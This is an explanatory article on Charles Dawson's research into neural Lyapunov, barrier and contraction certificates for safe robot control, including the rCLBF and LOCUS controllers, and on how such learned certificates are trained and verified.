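# Charles Dawson on safe robot control with learned neural certificates

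## Who Dawson is and how a learned certificate works

Charles Dawson is an engineer who works on the safety of robots and other automatically controlled systems. He studied engineering at Harvey Mudd College, then earned a doctorate at MIT in Chuchu Fan's Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM). In *Root-cause failure analysis and repair for autonomous systems* (2023), from his fourth year there, Dawson said he aimed to help engineers "more confidently design, debug, and deploy autonomous systems". His thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to* (May 2024), deals mostly with predicting failures before deployment. He has since turned to energy. MIT REALM's *People* page lists his next post as a US Department of Energy fellowship, and Massachusetts DOER's *Technical Potential of Load Management in the Commonwealth* (2025) lists him on the core team of a state study of how far electricity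 demand can shift away from peak hours. On his website, Dawson reports leading robotics at Marble Technologies, where he delivered a pick-and-place system for food processing in three months. He also writes on the site that he uses robots to fight climate change, and he counts power grids, buildings, and HVAC as robots.

### An old idea with no general method

As a doctoral student, Dawson wrote the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) with Fan and Sicun Gao, a computer scientist at UC San Diego. It introduced readers to a family of methods that were then only a few years old, and *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* published it in 2023. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) still cites the survey as an informative introduction.

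The survey starts from the familiar problem that engineers can now train neural networks to be very good controllers, but nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will ever drive the robot into a wall. A controller, also called a policy, is a rule that turns a robot's state or sensor readings into a control input. One way to answer such a question is to use a certificate, which is a function of the state that proves a property of the controlled system if it meets stated conditions everywhere in a region. Certificates are attractive because these conditions are local. They concern the direction of motion at each state, but together they prove the property for all future time, so nobody has to simulate the future to check them.

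Certificates of this sort date back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work in the late 1800s, but they are hard to find. For most of the time since, engineers had no general method that scaled. They had to guess a functional form for each new system and then tune the coefficients, which Dawson and colleagues say took "a good deal of intuition and luck".

Sum-of-squares optimisation came closest. If a polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it can never be negative, and a convex optimiser can search for such a sum efficiently. The method has several weaknesses:

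- It needs polynomial dynamics.
- Its cost grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials.
- The problem stops being convex, and often runs into numerical trouble, once the engineer wants to find the controller and the certificate at the same time.
- Someone has to choose the monomials (the products of state variables that make up the polynomial) in advance, and Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, point out that the best choice can be hard to determine.

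Chang, Roohi and Gao raised a more basic obstacle in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). Some very simple systems are stable everywhere but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

A neural certificate replaces the polynomial with a neural network and finds it by training. In principle, a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function as well as a network can, so the argument for networks is that their size grows more slowly as state variables are added. Going from 6 state variables to 12 raises the number of possible monomials of degree up to 4 from 210 to 1,820, but only doubles the number of weights feeding a first layer of 64 units, from 384 to 768.

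### What the three certificates prove

The dynamics model x' = f(x, u) gives the rate of change of the state x (say, position and speed) under the control input u (say, a motor torque). Once a controller u = π(x) sets the input, the model becomes x' = f(x, π(x)), and the starting state alone determines every later state.

A **Lyapunov function** V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a goal state. V must be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and its rate of change along the motion, dV/dt, must be negative everywhere except at the goal. The usual example is the energy draining out of a swinging pendulum. Since V only falls, the system can never leave a set of the form "all states with V at most c", and since V cannot fall below zero, it keeps approaching its minimum at the goal. If the conditions hold only in a limited region, a trajectory could leave that region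 while V is still falling, so the guarantee covers only starting states whose whole level set of V fits inside the region. Engineers call a set of such starting states a region of attraction.

A Lyapunov function alone does not prove that the robot stays safe on the way to its goal. Chang and colleagues note that a stable system can move arbitrarily far away before it comes back.

A **barrier function** h certifies safety directly. In the survey's convention, h is zero or negative inside a safe set that contains every permitted starting state, and positive at every unsafe state. (Much of the literature, including Ames, Coogan and colleagues' *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), uses the opposite sign.) h must also satisfy dh/dt ≤ −γh for some positive constant γ, or more generally dh/dt ≤ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so dh/dt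 cannot be positive and the system cannot cross. The first inequality also implies that h(t) ≤ h(0)e^(−γt) at all later times, so h stays at or below zero if it starts there.

Deep inside the safe set, h is well below zero and the condition allows it to rise, so the robot may move toward the boundary as long as it slows down on approach. Earlier versions of the condition did not allow h to rise anywhere. This also keeps the system inside every smaller level set it enters, which Ames and colleagues consider stricter than safety requires. They trace the boundary condition back to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s.

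Many robots have no fixed goal, since their job is to follow a moving reference path. For them there is the **contraction metric**, which proves that neighbouring trajectories converge. It is a matrix M(x), positive definite at every state, that assigns a squared length δxᵀMδx to the small displacement δx between two neighbouring trajectories. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of x' with respect to x under the chosen controller. The condition is

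dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2λM, with λ > 0,

where the inequality between matrices means that it holds for every displacement δx. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give a short proof. Differentiate the squared length along the motion and the left-hand side appears, so the squared length decays at a rate of at least 2λ and the length at a rate of at least λ. A path joining two distant trajectories is a chain of such small displacements, and the whole chain therefore shrinks like e^(−λt). If the reference path is one that the system is able to follow, the robot converges to it.

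Their example x' = −x + e^t shows how much this differs from ordinary stability. Any two solutions approach each other at rate 1, but every solution goes to infinity.

In all three cases, the rates of change come from the dynamics model. A valid certificate is therefore a proof about the model's equations, and it applies to the physical robot only as far as those equations describe the robot.

### From a certificate to a controller

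The certificates described so far are for a given controller. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) or control barrier function (CBF) requires only that some available input satisfy the condition at every state. An engineer can then use the certificate to build a controller that picks such an input.

This is easy for the large class of systems whose dynamics have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where the input enters linearly. In that case dV/dt and dh/dt are linear in u, so each condition is a linear inequality on the input. At every control step, a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program (QP) finds the permitted input closest to a preferred one, which can come from any source, including an untrusted neural network. The QP is called a "filter" because it leaves the preferred input unchanged if it already meets the condition, and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

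A one-dimensional example illustrates the two conditions. Let x' = x + u, so that without input the state keeps moving away from zero. Suppose the current state is x = 2 and the preferred input is u = 0.

In this example, V = x² and dV/dt must be at most −V. The derivative is 2x(x + u). At x = 2, the derivative is 8 + 4u and V is 4, so 8 + 4u ≤ −4 and the input u must be at most −3. The filter returns −3, and the state moves back towards zero at speed 1.

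Now suppose the state only has to stay at or below 3. Take h = x − 3 and require dh/dt ≤ −h. Here dh/dt is 2 + u and h is −1, so 2 + u ≤ 1, and u need only be at most −1. The filter returns −1. The state still moves towards the limit at speed 1, but if the filter keeps running, the state follows x(t) = 3 − e^(−t), which approaches 3 without reaching it.

Staying safe can therefore require less than converging, but it can also permit unwanted behaviour. At x = −2, the barrier condition accepts u = 0, and the state then diverges towards minus infinity while still counting as safe by this definition.

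The phrase "at every state" matters because a function can meet the condition at one state and fail it at another. Suppose the actuator can deliver no input stronger than 2 in either direction. At x = 2 the barrier filter can still apply the −1 it needs. But the input it needs is 3 − 2x, which passes −2 when the state reaches 2.5. Beyond that point the program has no solution, and x crosses its limit. With that actuator, h = x − 3 was never a valid control barrier function, even though it passed the check at x = 2.

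Robots usually need both properties, so the survey gives a combined program. It enforces the barrier condition strictly but allows the Lyapunov condition to be violated by an amount r, which it penalizes. The robot may stop making progress for a while to stay safe, or stop permanently if no safe direction leads closer to the goal. Dawson and his co-authors call the permanent stop deadlock, and one way they list to alleviate it is to use a single function as both certificates.

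### How the training works

Each certificate comes down to a list of conditions cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 that must hold at every state x in the region. Networks learn best from a single number to be minimised, so the method turns the list into one:

1. Sample a large number N of states from the region, usually at random.
2. At each sampled state xⱼ, compute how badly each condition fails. The penalty is max(cᵢ(xⱼ), 0), which is zero wherever the condition holds.
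3. Average the penalties over the samples and add them up with weights αᵢ, which the engineer tunes by trial: L = Σᵢ (αᵢ/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ), 0).
4. Adjust the weights of the network by gradient descent to reduce L, and repeat.

Training needs no human labels or expert demonstrations, because the certificate conditions provide a score for every state. For continuous-time systems, the network needs smooth activation functions such as tanh, because dV/dt depends on the slope of V.

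The survey's first worked example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. The state consists of the rod's angle and angular velocity, and the input is a torque. Dawson and colleagues represent V as a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and train it on 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a rectangle. At each sampled state they solve the QP for the condition dV/dt ≤ −V, rather than using a separate controller network. The QP can relax the condition by an amount r, but its objective penalizes r. A positive r means that no input meets the condition at that state, or that only a very large one does.

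The loss weights the average of r by 1,000 and the value of V at the upright position by 10. Two further terms, each with weight 1, penalise increases in V, one using the exact derivative and the other a short simulated time step. These two are not strictly necessary but can help training. None of the four terms directly penalises a negative V, but the survey mentions that having the network output a vector ω(x) and setting V = ωᵀω rules it out. In the published plot, V drops to zero at the upright position and decreases along every trajectory. This is encouraging, though the survey calls the pendulum a toy example.

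A barrier function is trained the same way but with different penalties. The survey's example is a spacecraft that must stay near a target without getting too close. Each sample is labelled safe or unsafe according to the distance limits. The loss penalises positive h at safe samples, negative h at unsafe ones, and any relaxation that the barrier QP needs. The network is larger, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and trains on 100,000 samples.

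Sometimes the engineer also wants an explicit controller, commonly a second network. The same loss can train both, because dV/dt depends on the slope of V and on how the controller moves the system. Gradient descent can therefore fix a violation by changing either the certificate or the controller. The engineer can also combine the certificate loss with a reward, using reinforcement learning, or with a penalty for departing from an expert controller.

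The survey's ground vehicle is an example of that last kind. Its expert is model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a sequence of future inputs and may be too slow for a small onboard computer. Dawson and his co-authors trained an imitation that needs less computation, together with a contraction metric, using 100 random reference paths of ten seconds each. The imitation tracked a path that was not in the training data, even though it lacked the MPC controller's one-second preview of the reference. They plot only one such path, so the result illustrates the method more than it tests it.

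### Where the survey stands, and its warning

Neural Lyapunov functions were first proposed in 1994, but early attempts covered only very small systems, and some included no demonstration. One of the first practical versions came in 2018, when Richards and colleagues learned a certificate for an existing controller. They expanded its region of attraction by simulating states just beyond the current edge, and demonstrated the result on a simulated pendulum. A year later, Chang and colleagues were the first to learn the controller and the Lyapunov function jointly. Their loss, the "Lyapunov risk", is the penalty described above applied to a Lyapunov function, and they paired training with a solver that searches for states where the conditions fail. They reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. Gao co-wrote both that paper and the survey,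 so the survey partly covers Gao's own work.

Work has continued since. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) addresses the same problem of learning a certificate and a controller together, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to produce certificates for automated checkers to verify.

REALM's own page, MIT AeroAstro's *Certified Learning for Control*, describes certificates as "data-driven proofs". A proof requires the conditions to hold at every state in the region, but the training loss measures them only at the samples. The pendulum's 10,000 samples cover two dimensions about as densely as a 100 by 100 grid. The spacecraft has six state variables, so its 100,000 samples are equivalent to a grid with fewer than seven points along each axis, and violations between those points could go undetected. Engineers have ways to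 check the gaps, but training does not include these checks. Dawson and colleagues state that zero loss on the samples "does not guarantee that the certificate is valid" and offers only statistical evidence that it is.

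## Trials of two controllers built on learned certificates

A certificate for one dynamics model gives no guarantee for a robot that is heavier than the model assumes. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for one function that certifies, for a range of models, that a robot will stay safe and reach its goal. They call it a robust control Lyapunov-barrier function, or rCLBF.

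### One function for a range of models

An rCLBF is a function V of the state that meets these conditions, for some positive constants c and λ:

- V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else.
- V is at most c at every safe state and greater than c at every unsafe state.
- At every state, and for each extreme value of the uncertain parameters, some input makes dV/dt ≤ −λV.

If the controller always finds such an input, V is a Lyapunov function, so the robot approaches the goal and never leaves the set where V ≤ c. That set contains every safe state and no unsafe one. A valid rCLBF also has no separate barrier condition to conflict with progress, so it rules out the deadlock that can occur when a controller uses two certificates.

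The robustness comes from an argument about averages. Let θ stand for the uncertain parameters, and let the dynamics be x' = f_θ(x) + g_θ(x)u, where f_θ and g_θ are affine in θ (a constant plus a linear term). Suppose that θ lies in the convex hull of a few extreme values θ₁, …, θₖ, which means that it is a weighted average Σ wᵢθᵢ with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For a fixed state and input, dV/dt is also affine in θ, so its value at θ is the same weighted average of its values at the extremes. If one input keeps dV/dt at or below −λV at every extreme, it therefore does so for every θ in the hull.

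The earlier example x' = x + u, with V = x², shows how uncertainty about a system can require a stronger input. Suppose the system is instead x' = θx + u, where θ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. At x = 2, the condition dV/dt ≤ −V becomes 8θ + 4u ≤ −4. The input must be at most −2 if θ is 0.5, and at most −4 if θ is 1.5. An input of −4 therefore works for the whole range, but an engineer who knew that θ was exactly 1 could use −3.

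The theorem covers only controllers whose input meets the condition at all the extremes at once, so it assumes that such an input exists. There may be none, even if each extreme has a suitable input of its own. An example is x' = x + θu, with θ between −1 and 1, again at x = 2. The input must be at most −3 if θ is 1 and at least 3 if θ is −1, so no input works for both. If θ is 0, the input has no effect.

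A milder form of the problem appears at the goal. A hovering drone needs thrust equal to its weight, so if its mass is uncertain, no single thrust can hold it still for every possible mass. A smooth controller then settles slightly above or below the target. Dawson and colleagues report a steady-state error in cases like this, where no single input keeps the system at the goal for all parameter values.

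### Seven simulated benchmarks

Training follows the sampling procedure described earlier and penalizes violations of the conditions above. To measure violations of the decay condition, the method trains a second network, the "proof controller", which produces a candidate input at each sample. This network is used only to show that a suitable input exists.

When the robot runs, a QP filter replaces the proof controller, with one decay inequality for each extreme value of θ. In REALM's released code, the preferred input comes by default from a standard linear controller computed from the linearised dynamics. The QP can relax the inequalities when no input satisfies them all, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

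Dawson and colleagues compared the controller with robust MPC, a version of MPC that plans for a range of parameter values. They used seven simulated systems:

- a simple kinematic car and a car model that allows sideslip, both of which had to follow a path
- a quadrotor in three dimensions
- a drone flying near the ground, with a learned model of the extra lift there
- a Segway
- a quadrotor in two dimensions, with obstacles
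- a satellite approaching a target under safety constraints

The largest differences were in safety. The Segway stayed safe in 100% of trials with the rCLBF controller and 21% with MPC, and the satellite stayed safe in 100% with the rCLBF controller and 39% with MPC. The 2D quadrotor reached its goal without a collision in 83% of trials with the rCLBF controller and 53% with MPC. The rCLBF controller needed about 4 to 19 milliseconds per step, and MPC needed 173 to 337. But MPC tracked more accurately with the sideslip car and the 3D quadrotor.

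MPC planned with linearised models, which are accurate only near the point of linearisation. A Segway or a quadrotor dodging an obstacle can move far from that point, so part of the safety gap in the comparison probably comes from the linearisation and not from the lack of a certificate. But the simulation also helped MPC by running slower than real time, so that the robot did not move while MPC computed. A real robot would have kept moving for a sixth to a third of a second before each new input arrived.

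There were no hardware tests, which the paper explains in a section on the pandemic. In their later survey, Dawson and colleagues list the problems that hardware adds: errors in the state estimate, delays, outside disturbances, dynamics missing from the model, and actuator limits. Of these problems, an rCLBF handles only uncertainty in parameters, and only when the form and bounds of that uncertainty are known.

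### Small violations

The learned functions did not meet their conditions everywhere. Dawson and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices through the state space and reported violations of 0.073 for the 2D quadrotor, 0.055 for the satellite, 0.0225 for the kinematic car and 0.00019 for the 3D quadrotor. They found none for the sideslip car. The 2D quadrotor had the largest figure and also failed in 17% of its trials, but this alone does not show that the violations caused the failures.

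A slice through the satellite's state space varies two of the six state variables and fixes the other four, so it can reveal a violation but cannot rule out a larger one elsewhere.

The paper's defence is that small violations may be harmless, and it appeals to the theory of "almost Lyapunov" functions. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, studied a function V that falls at a steady rate throughout a region except in some bad patches, where it may even rise. They proved that trajectories still approach a neighbourhood of the goal if, among other conditions:

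- each connected patch has a volume below some threshold
- V never rises too fast
- the system does not come to rest anywhere in the region, which excludes a neighbourhood of the goal

Their argument is geometric. The rate of change of V cannot jump, so every state where V rises is surrounded by a ball of bad states. A trajectory along which V rises therefore sweeps out a tube inside the patch. If the patch is small, the trajectory has to leave it before V can rise more than it falls overall.

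The conclusion is weaker than an ordinary Lyapunov proof's, because trajectories must start slightly inside the region's outer edge and are guaranteed only to get near the goal. With an rCLBF, a robot that starts with V far enough below c would still stay out of the unsafe set.

Liu and colleagues calculate how small a patch must be in a two-dimensional example, a ring between radius 0.7 and radius 1. The threshold is just under 0.0004, or about one part in 4,000 of the ring's area. They call it "rather conservative", so larger patches may also be harmless, but the theorem does not cover them. The threshold is proportional to the cross-section of the tube, whose radius in the example is 0.0021. In six dimensions, a tube of that radius has a cross-section of about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

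To use the theorem, an engineer must bound the volume of every bad patch. Two-dimensional slices of a six-dimensional space cannot provide that bound because they have no volume in that space. The theory makes it plausible that the violations are harmless but does not prove it for these controllers. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that good performance is no substitute for rigorous verification. REALM, whose repository holds the code for this controller and the Lidar controller described next, also warns users that it "cannot guarantee the safety of our controllers" on their own systems.

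### A certificate that reads Lidar

An rCLBF is a function of the robot's state, and training fixes which states count as unsafe, so the certificate is no longer valid if an obstacle moves. In *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by defining certificates on sensor readings. Their controller, LOCUS, uses a Lidar scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of its laser beams. LOCUS also needs the range and bearing to the goal, but no map.

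LOCUS uses two certificates, a barrier function h that takes the Lidar points as input and a Lyapunov function V that takes the range and bearing. Since the controller acts in discrete steps, the barrier condition compares successive values of h. Some control input must make the next value at most α times the current one, where 0 ≤ α < 1. If α is 0.9 and h is −1, the next value can be at most −0.9, so h can rise towards zero but cannot cross it.

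The barrier function h is the required clearance minus the distance to the nearest Lidar point, plus a term learned by a neural network. The learned term adjusts h so that a suitable control input exists, which distance alone does not ensure for a car that cannot move sideways. V is likewise the sum of a learned term, the squared distance to the goal, and a penalty for facing away from the goal.

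To choose an input, LOCUS has to predict the next scan. For each input in a grid, it computes how far the robot would move and turn, shifts the current Lidar points the opposite way, and evaluates h and V on the result. This is quick, but the real scan can differ from the prediction, for example when the robot rounds a corner and a hidden surface comes into view. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees then no longer strictly apply, and suggest adding a margin to the conditions to compensate.

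### Getting out of dead ends

With two separate certificates, deadlock is possible again, for example when a U-shaped wall stands between the robot and its goal. LOCUS escapes by switching between two modes, and the barrier condition applies in both.

In goal-seeking mode, the robot picks a small input that meets both conditions. If no input meets them, it records the current values of h and V and starts exploring. It ignores V and moves at random among states where h stays close to its recorded value, which takes the robot around the obstacle at a roughly constant clearance. It returns to goal-seeking only when V has fallen below a fixed fraction of its recorded value.

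This rule prevents deadlock. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the robot gets stuck where V is 10. It must find a place where V is below 9 before it heads for the goal again, and V then keeps falling until the robot next gets stuck. After that it must get below 0.9 times the new, lower value. The robot can therefore never get stuck at the same value twice, and the values at which it gets stuck shrink towards zero.

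The proof has a number of premises:

- Both certificates are valid.
- A safe path to the goal exists.
- The level sets of h close up around obstacles, so that the robot can circle them.
- Random exploration eventually covers the area around the obstacle, though the proof gives no time limit.
- The Lidar readings contain no noise.
- No obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between neighbouring beams.

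The condition on thin obstacles is demanding because the robot in the hardware test used 32 beams, spaced 11.25 degrees apart. One metre away, neighbouring beams are almost 20 centimetres apart, so the robot could miss a table leg until it was much closer.

To check the certificates, Dawson and colleagues sampled 100,000 states and for each one found an input that met the barrier condition. They note that this "falls short of a formal proof", and that sensor noise and errors in the lookahead could break the guarantees in practice.

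### How LOCUS performed

The main test used a simulated car in 500 randomised environments. Each trial lasted at most ten seconds. LOCUS had no collisions and reached the goal in 93.2% of trials. Some of its failures occurred because obstacles hid the goal. MPC stayed safe in 99.6% of trials and reached the goal in 90.4%.

These differences are small. MPC's safety rate corresponds to two collisions in 500 trials, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Even zero collisions in 500 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6%. The difference in computing time is clearer, with LOCUS needing 18 milliseconds per step and MPC 102, slightly more than the 100 milliseconds available at ten steps per second.

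LOCUS also had higher safety and success rates than two other learned controllers. One used a barrier function of the state and had in effect memorised the positions of the training obstacles. Its failure in new environments is therefore unsurprising, though it confirms the reason for using sensor readings. The other was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the same inputs as LOCUS, which makes it the fairer comparison. LOCUS reached the goal almost twice as quickly. In the example plotted in the paper, the reinforcement-learning controller stayed safe but could not steer precisely enough to get through a gap.

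The team ran the hardware test on a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues note in *LOCUS*, the project's web page, that the certificates moved from simulation to the robot without retraining. Conditions were worse than those assumed in the theory. The Lidar delivered five scans a second but the controller ran at ten steps a second, so half the steps used an old scan, and the readings contained noise and false detections. The robot still escaped a trap, avoided an obstacle that someone threw into its path, and reached the goal. When it used the TurtleBot's own mapping system and a path planner instead, the robot got stuck when the new obstacle appeared and recovered only after turning on the spot to rebuild its map. Dawson and colleagues give no success rate over repeated hardware runs, so the test shows that the controller can work on a real robot but not how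 reliably.

The lookahead is also hard to extend to cameras, because predicting the next image is much harder than shifting a set of Lidar points. In the survey, Dawson and colleagues describe certificates on sensor readings as "proofs-of-concept" and say that researchers still need to work out how errors in predicted images affect safety.

### Unfamiliar sensor readings

The LOCUS trials used new arrangements of obstacles, but a robot may also meet objects or conditions unlike anything in its training data. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) measured how much such differences can affect a controller, though they did not test LOCUS. Their baseline was an ordinary barrier filter with a hand-designed barrier function. The function depends on the distance and direction to an obstacle, which a neural network estimated from the sensor data.

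In the race car simulation, the network learned from Lidar scans of round obstacles with a radius of at most half a metre. The filter had no collisions in 1,000 runs with obstacles like these, but it collided in 18% of runs with squares, triangles and stars whose sides were 1.5 to 2 metres long. The barrier function was the same in both cases, but the estimates it received were worse for the unfamiliar obstacles.

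Yun and Azizan's remedy, ATOM-CBF, makes the filter more conservative when the network's output is more uncertain. On familiar data, they record the largest ratio of the network's error to an uncertainty score, after removing outliers. During operation, the filter multiplies this ratio by the current score to get an error margin, and tightens the barrier condition by that amount. Yun and Azizan tried computing the score with Deep Ensembles, which measures how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ, and with SCOD, which uses a single network and estimates how much an input differs from its training data.

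| Filter, on unfamiliar obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with Deep Ensembles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both versions eliminated the collisions, but Deep Ensembles left the car stuck in two-thirds of its runs. SCOD did much better, though only with careful tuning. When Yun and Azizan kept the outliers in the calibration data, its success rate dropped to 28.3%. The range given by SCOD's margin contained the true distance only about 21% of the time, so the margin did not reliably bound the error. The absence of collisions is therefore an experimental result rather than a proven one, and Yun and Azizan claim only "empirical safety assurances".

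They also simulated a four-legged robot with a camera. The ordinary filter collided in 2% of trials with a familiar sphere in clear conditions, and in 97% with a cube in simulated fog. ATOM-CBF had no collisions in the fog. However, the robot had no goal to reach, and the preferred controller was designed to steer it at the obstacle, so a robot that stood still would also have had no collisions.

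LOCUS may be less exposed to this problem because its barrier function includes the measured distance to the nearest Lidar point rather than a network's estimate of it. But the function also includes a learned term, and the design does not guarantee that this term stays accurate on scans unlike those in training.

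## Checking that a learned certificate is valid

Training checks a certificate's conditions only at sampled states, so a trained certificate can still violate them, as happened in the rCLBF experiments. Verification tries to find these violations or rule them out. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues describe three ways to do this: statistical bounds, grids and solvers.

### Statistical bounds

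Testing the trained certificate on fresh samples is the check that requires the least computation. If no violation appears in N independent random states, violations fill at most about 3/N of the region, with 95% confidence. For the 100,000 states in the LOCUS check, that would be about 0.003%.

If the conditions hold with some margin at the samples, published bounds from statistical learning theory can extend the result, with high probability, to the whole region. This method needs little beyond the training code, but Dawson and colleagues note that the bounds tend to be conservative. They also cite a proof that the volume of violations shrinks to zero as training samples are added, though the proof covers only systems already known to be stable.

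Violations that occupy a small volume can still be dangerous. A barrier function has to keep the robot from crossing the boundary of the safe set, and that boundary is a surface with no volume. Violations could form a layer along part of it that is too thin for random samples to hit, and any trajectory that reached that part could leave the safe set.

### Grids

Checking a grid of points can give certainty if the engineer knows each condition's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the condition can change between points. Suppose the condition is c(x) ≤ 0, c has a Lipschitz constant of 10, and c is −0.1 at every grid point. Then c cannot rise above zero within 0.01 of any grid point, so in one dimension a spacing of 0.02 leaves no gaps.

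This test is also conservative. The constant is the steepest rate of change anywhere, so a valid certificate can fail because its margin is small in a place where the condition barely changes. The engineer often has only a loose upper bound on the constant, which makes the required margin even larger.

The bigger problem is the number of points. With 100 points per dimension, the two-state pendulum needs 10,000, but a nine-state quadrotor needs 10¹⁸. At a billion checks per second, checking the quadrotor's points would take about 32 years. An adaptive grid can use fewer points where the margin is large, but the computation still grows quickly with the number of state variables.

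### Solvers and counterexamples

A solver searches the region for a state that violates the conditions. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid for the model. If it finds one, the engineer adds this counterexample to the training data and trains again. Engineers usually use statistical bounds and grids only after training, whereas a solver can guide the training itself. Chang and colleagues trained their Lyapunov functions this way, and Dawson later used counterexamples in planning.

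The choice of solver depends on the network and the dynamics. A ReLU neuron is either "off", outputting zero for negative inputs, or "on", passing positive inputs through unchanged. Mixed-integer programming can represent this exactly, provided the dynamics are also piecewise linear. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers such as dReal, which reason about formulas over real numbers, can handle nonlinear dynamics. Ren, Xue and colleagues point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) that a proof from dReal is reliable but a reported violation may not be, because dReal allows a small numerical error.

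Both kinds of solver are slow, and their running time typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Thirty ReLU neurons have up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, on-off patterns. Dawson and colleagues cite demonstrations with 16 neurons for mixed-integer programming and up to 30 for SMT, and say that more advanced mixed-integer tools seemed limited to fewer than 200. They concluded in 2022 that no effective method yet scaled beyond about 100 neurons. Their own pendulum example has 128 hidden neurons, and their spacecraft example has 512.

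### What verifiers can handle now

Newer verifiers divide the region into pieces and bound the condition above and below by linear functions on each piece, which avoids exact reasoning about the whole network. A linear function on a box or a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so the check is quick. If the bounds prove that the condition holds on the piece, the verifier moves to the next one. If they prove a violation, the certificate is invalid. If they are too loose to prove either, the verifier splits the piece and tries again.

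Splitting helps because the bounds tighten quickly. On an interval of width w, the curve x² fits between two parallel lines with a vertical gap of w²/4, so halving the interval cuts the gap to a quarter.

The procedure can be done by hand for the earlier system x' = x + u, with inputs limited to ±2 and h = x − 3. The best available input near the limit is −2, which turns the barrier condition into 2x − 5 ≤ 0. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the left side is at most −1, so the condition holds throughout. Between 2 and 3, the left side ranges from −1 to 1. Splitting this interval at 2.5 gives one half where the condition holds and one where it fails.

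In continuous time, the condition on a neural certificate also involves the network's slope, which is a product of matrices, one per layer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a standard trick to find linear bounds on products. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, so ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀, where the right-hand side is linear in a and b.

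The new method verified barrier functions for six systems with two to four state variables, including a cart balancing a pole with a limited motor force. The largest network had 512 hidden neurons, in layers of 128, 256 and 128, and took 145 seconds to verify on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card. The solver dReal timed out on that network. On the two networks that dReal could verify, it took 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method.

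The number of neurons is therefore no longer the limit it was in 2022, at least for systems with few state variables. The difficulty of checking also depends heavily on the system. Checking networks with two layers of 64 neurons took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes and required examining from 1,432 to about 3 million pieces.

Ren and colleagues kept the reasoning exact but reduced the number of cases to check. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that share the same on-off pattern of neurons, and the system can leave the safe set only through its boundary. So they find one region that the boundary crosses, then follow the boundary, which they assume is connected, from region to region. In each region, they check that the motion never points out of the set. They prove that this test is necessary and sufficient, so a failure means the certificate is invalid.

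Of the 24 candidate certificates they tested, seven were invalid. A selection of the results shows how the cost grows:

| State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Running time, relative to the first row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1 | valid |
| 2 | 96, 96 | 200 | invalid |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 5,100 | valid |
| 4 | 48 | 2,600 | valid |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 90 | valid |
| 6 | 20 | 5,100 | valid |
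| 6 | 12, 12 | 8,000 | invalid |

With four state variables, increasing a single layer from 16 to 48 neurons multiplied the running time by about a thousand. A network of 20 neurons with six state variables took as long as a network of 192 neurons with three state variables.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use a general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, for Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics. This can save engineers from building a separate tool for each type of certificate. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds and splits the region as needed, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It can still run out of time and return "unknown".

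Engineers must restate some conditions in a form the verifier can check. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, while a Lyapunov proof concerns a level set of V, so the engineer uses it to prove that every state in the box either lies outside the level set or satisfies the decay condition. For continuous-time systems, the engineer also excludes a small neighbourhood of the goal, because V and dV/dt are both zero at the goal, which leaves no margin for approximate bounds. The resulting theorem guarantees that trajectories enter the neighbourhood and stay there, but not that they converge to the goal. Contraction takes more computation to check because it compares two nearby states, which doubles the number of variables.

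The linear bounds are differentiable, so they can also serve as a training loss. Training then reduces the worst-case violation over a whole piece, not just the violation at sampled points. Li and colleagues report that, for a 2D quadrotor with six state variables, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

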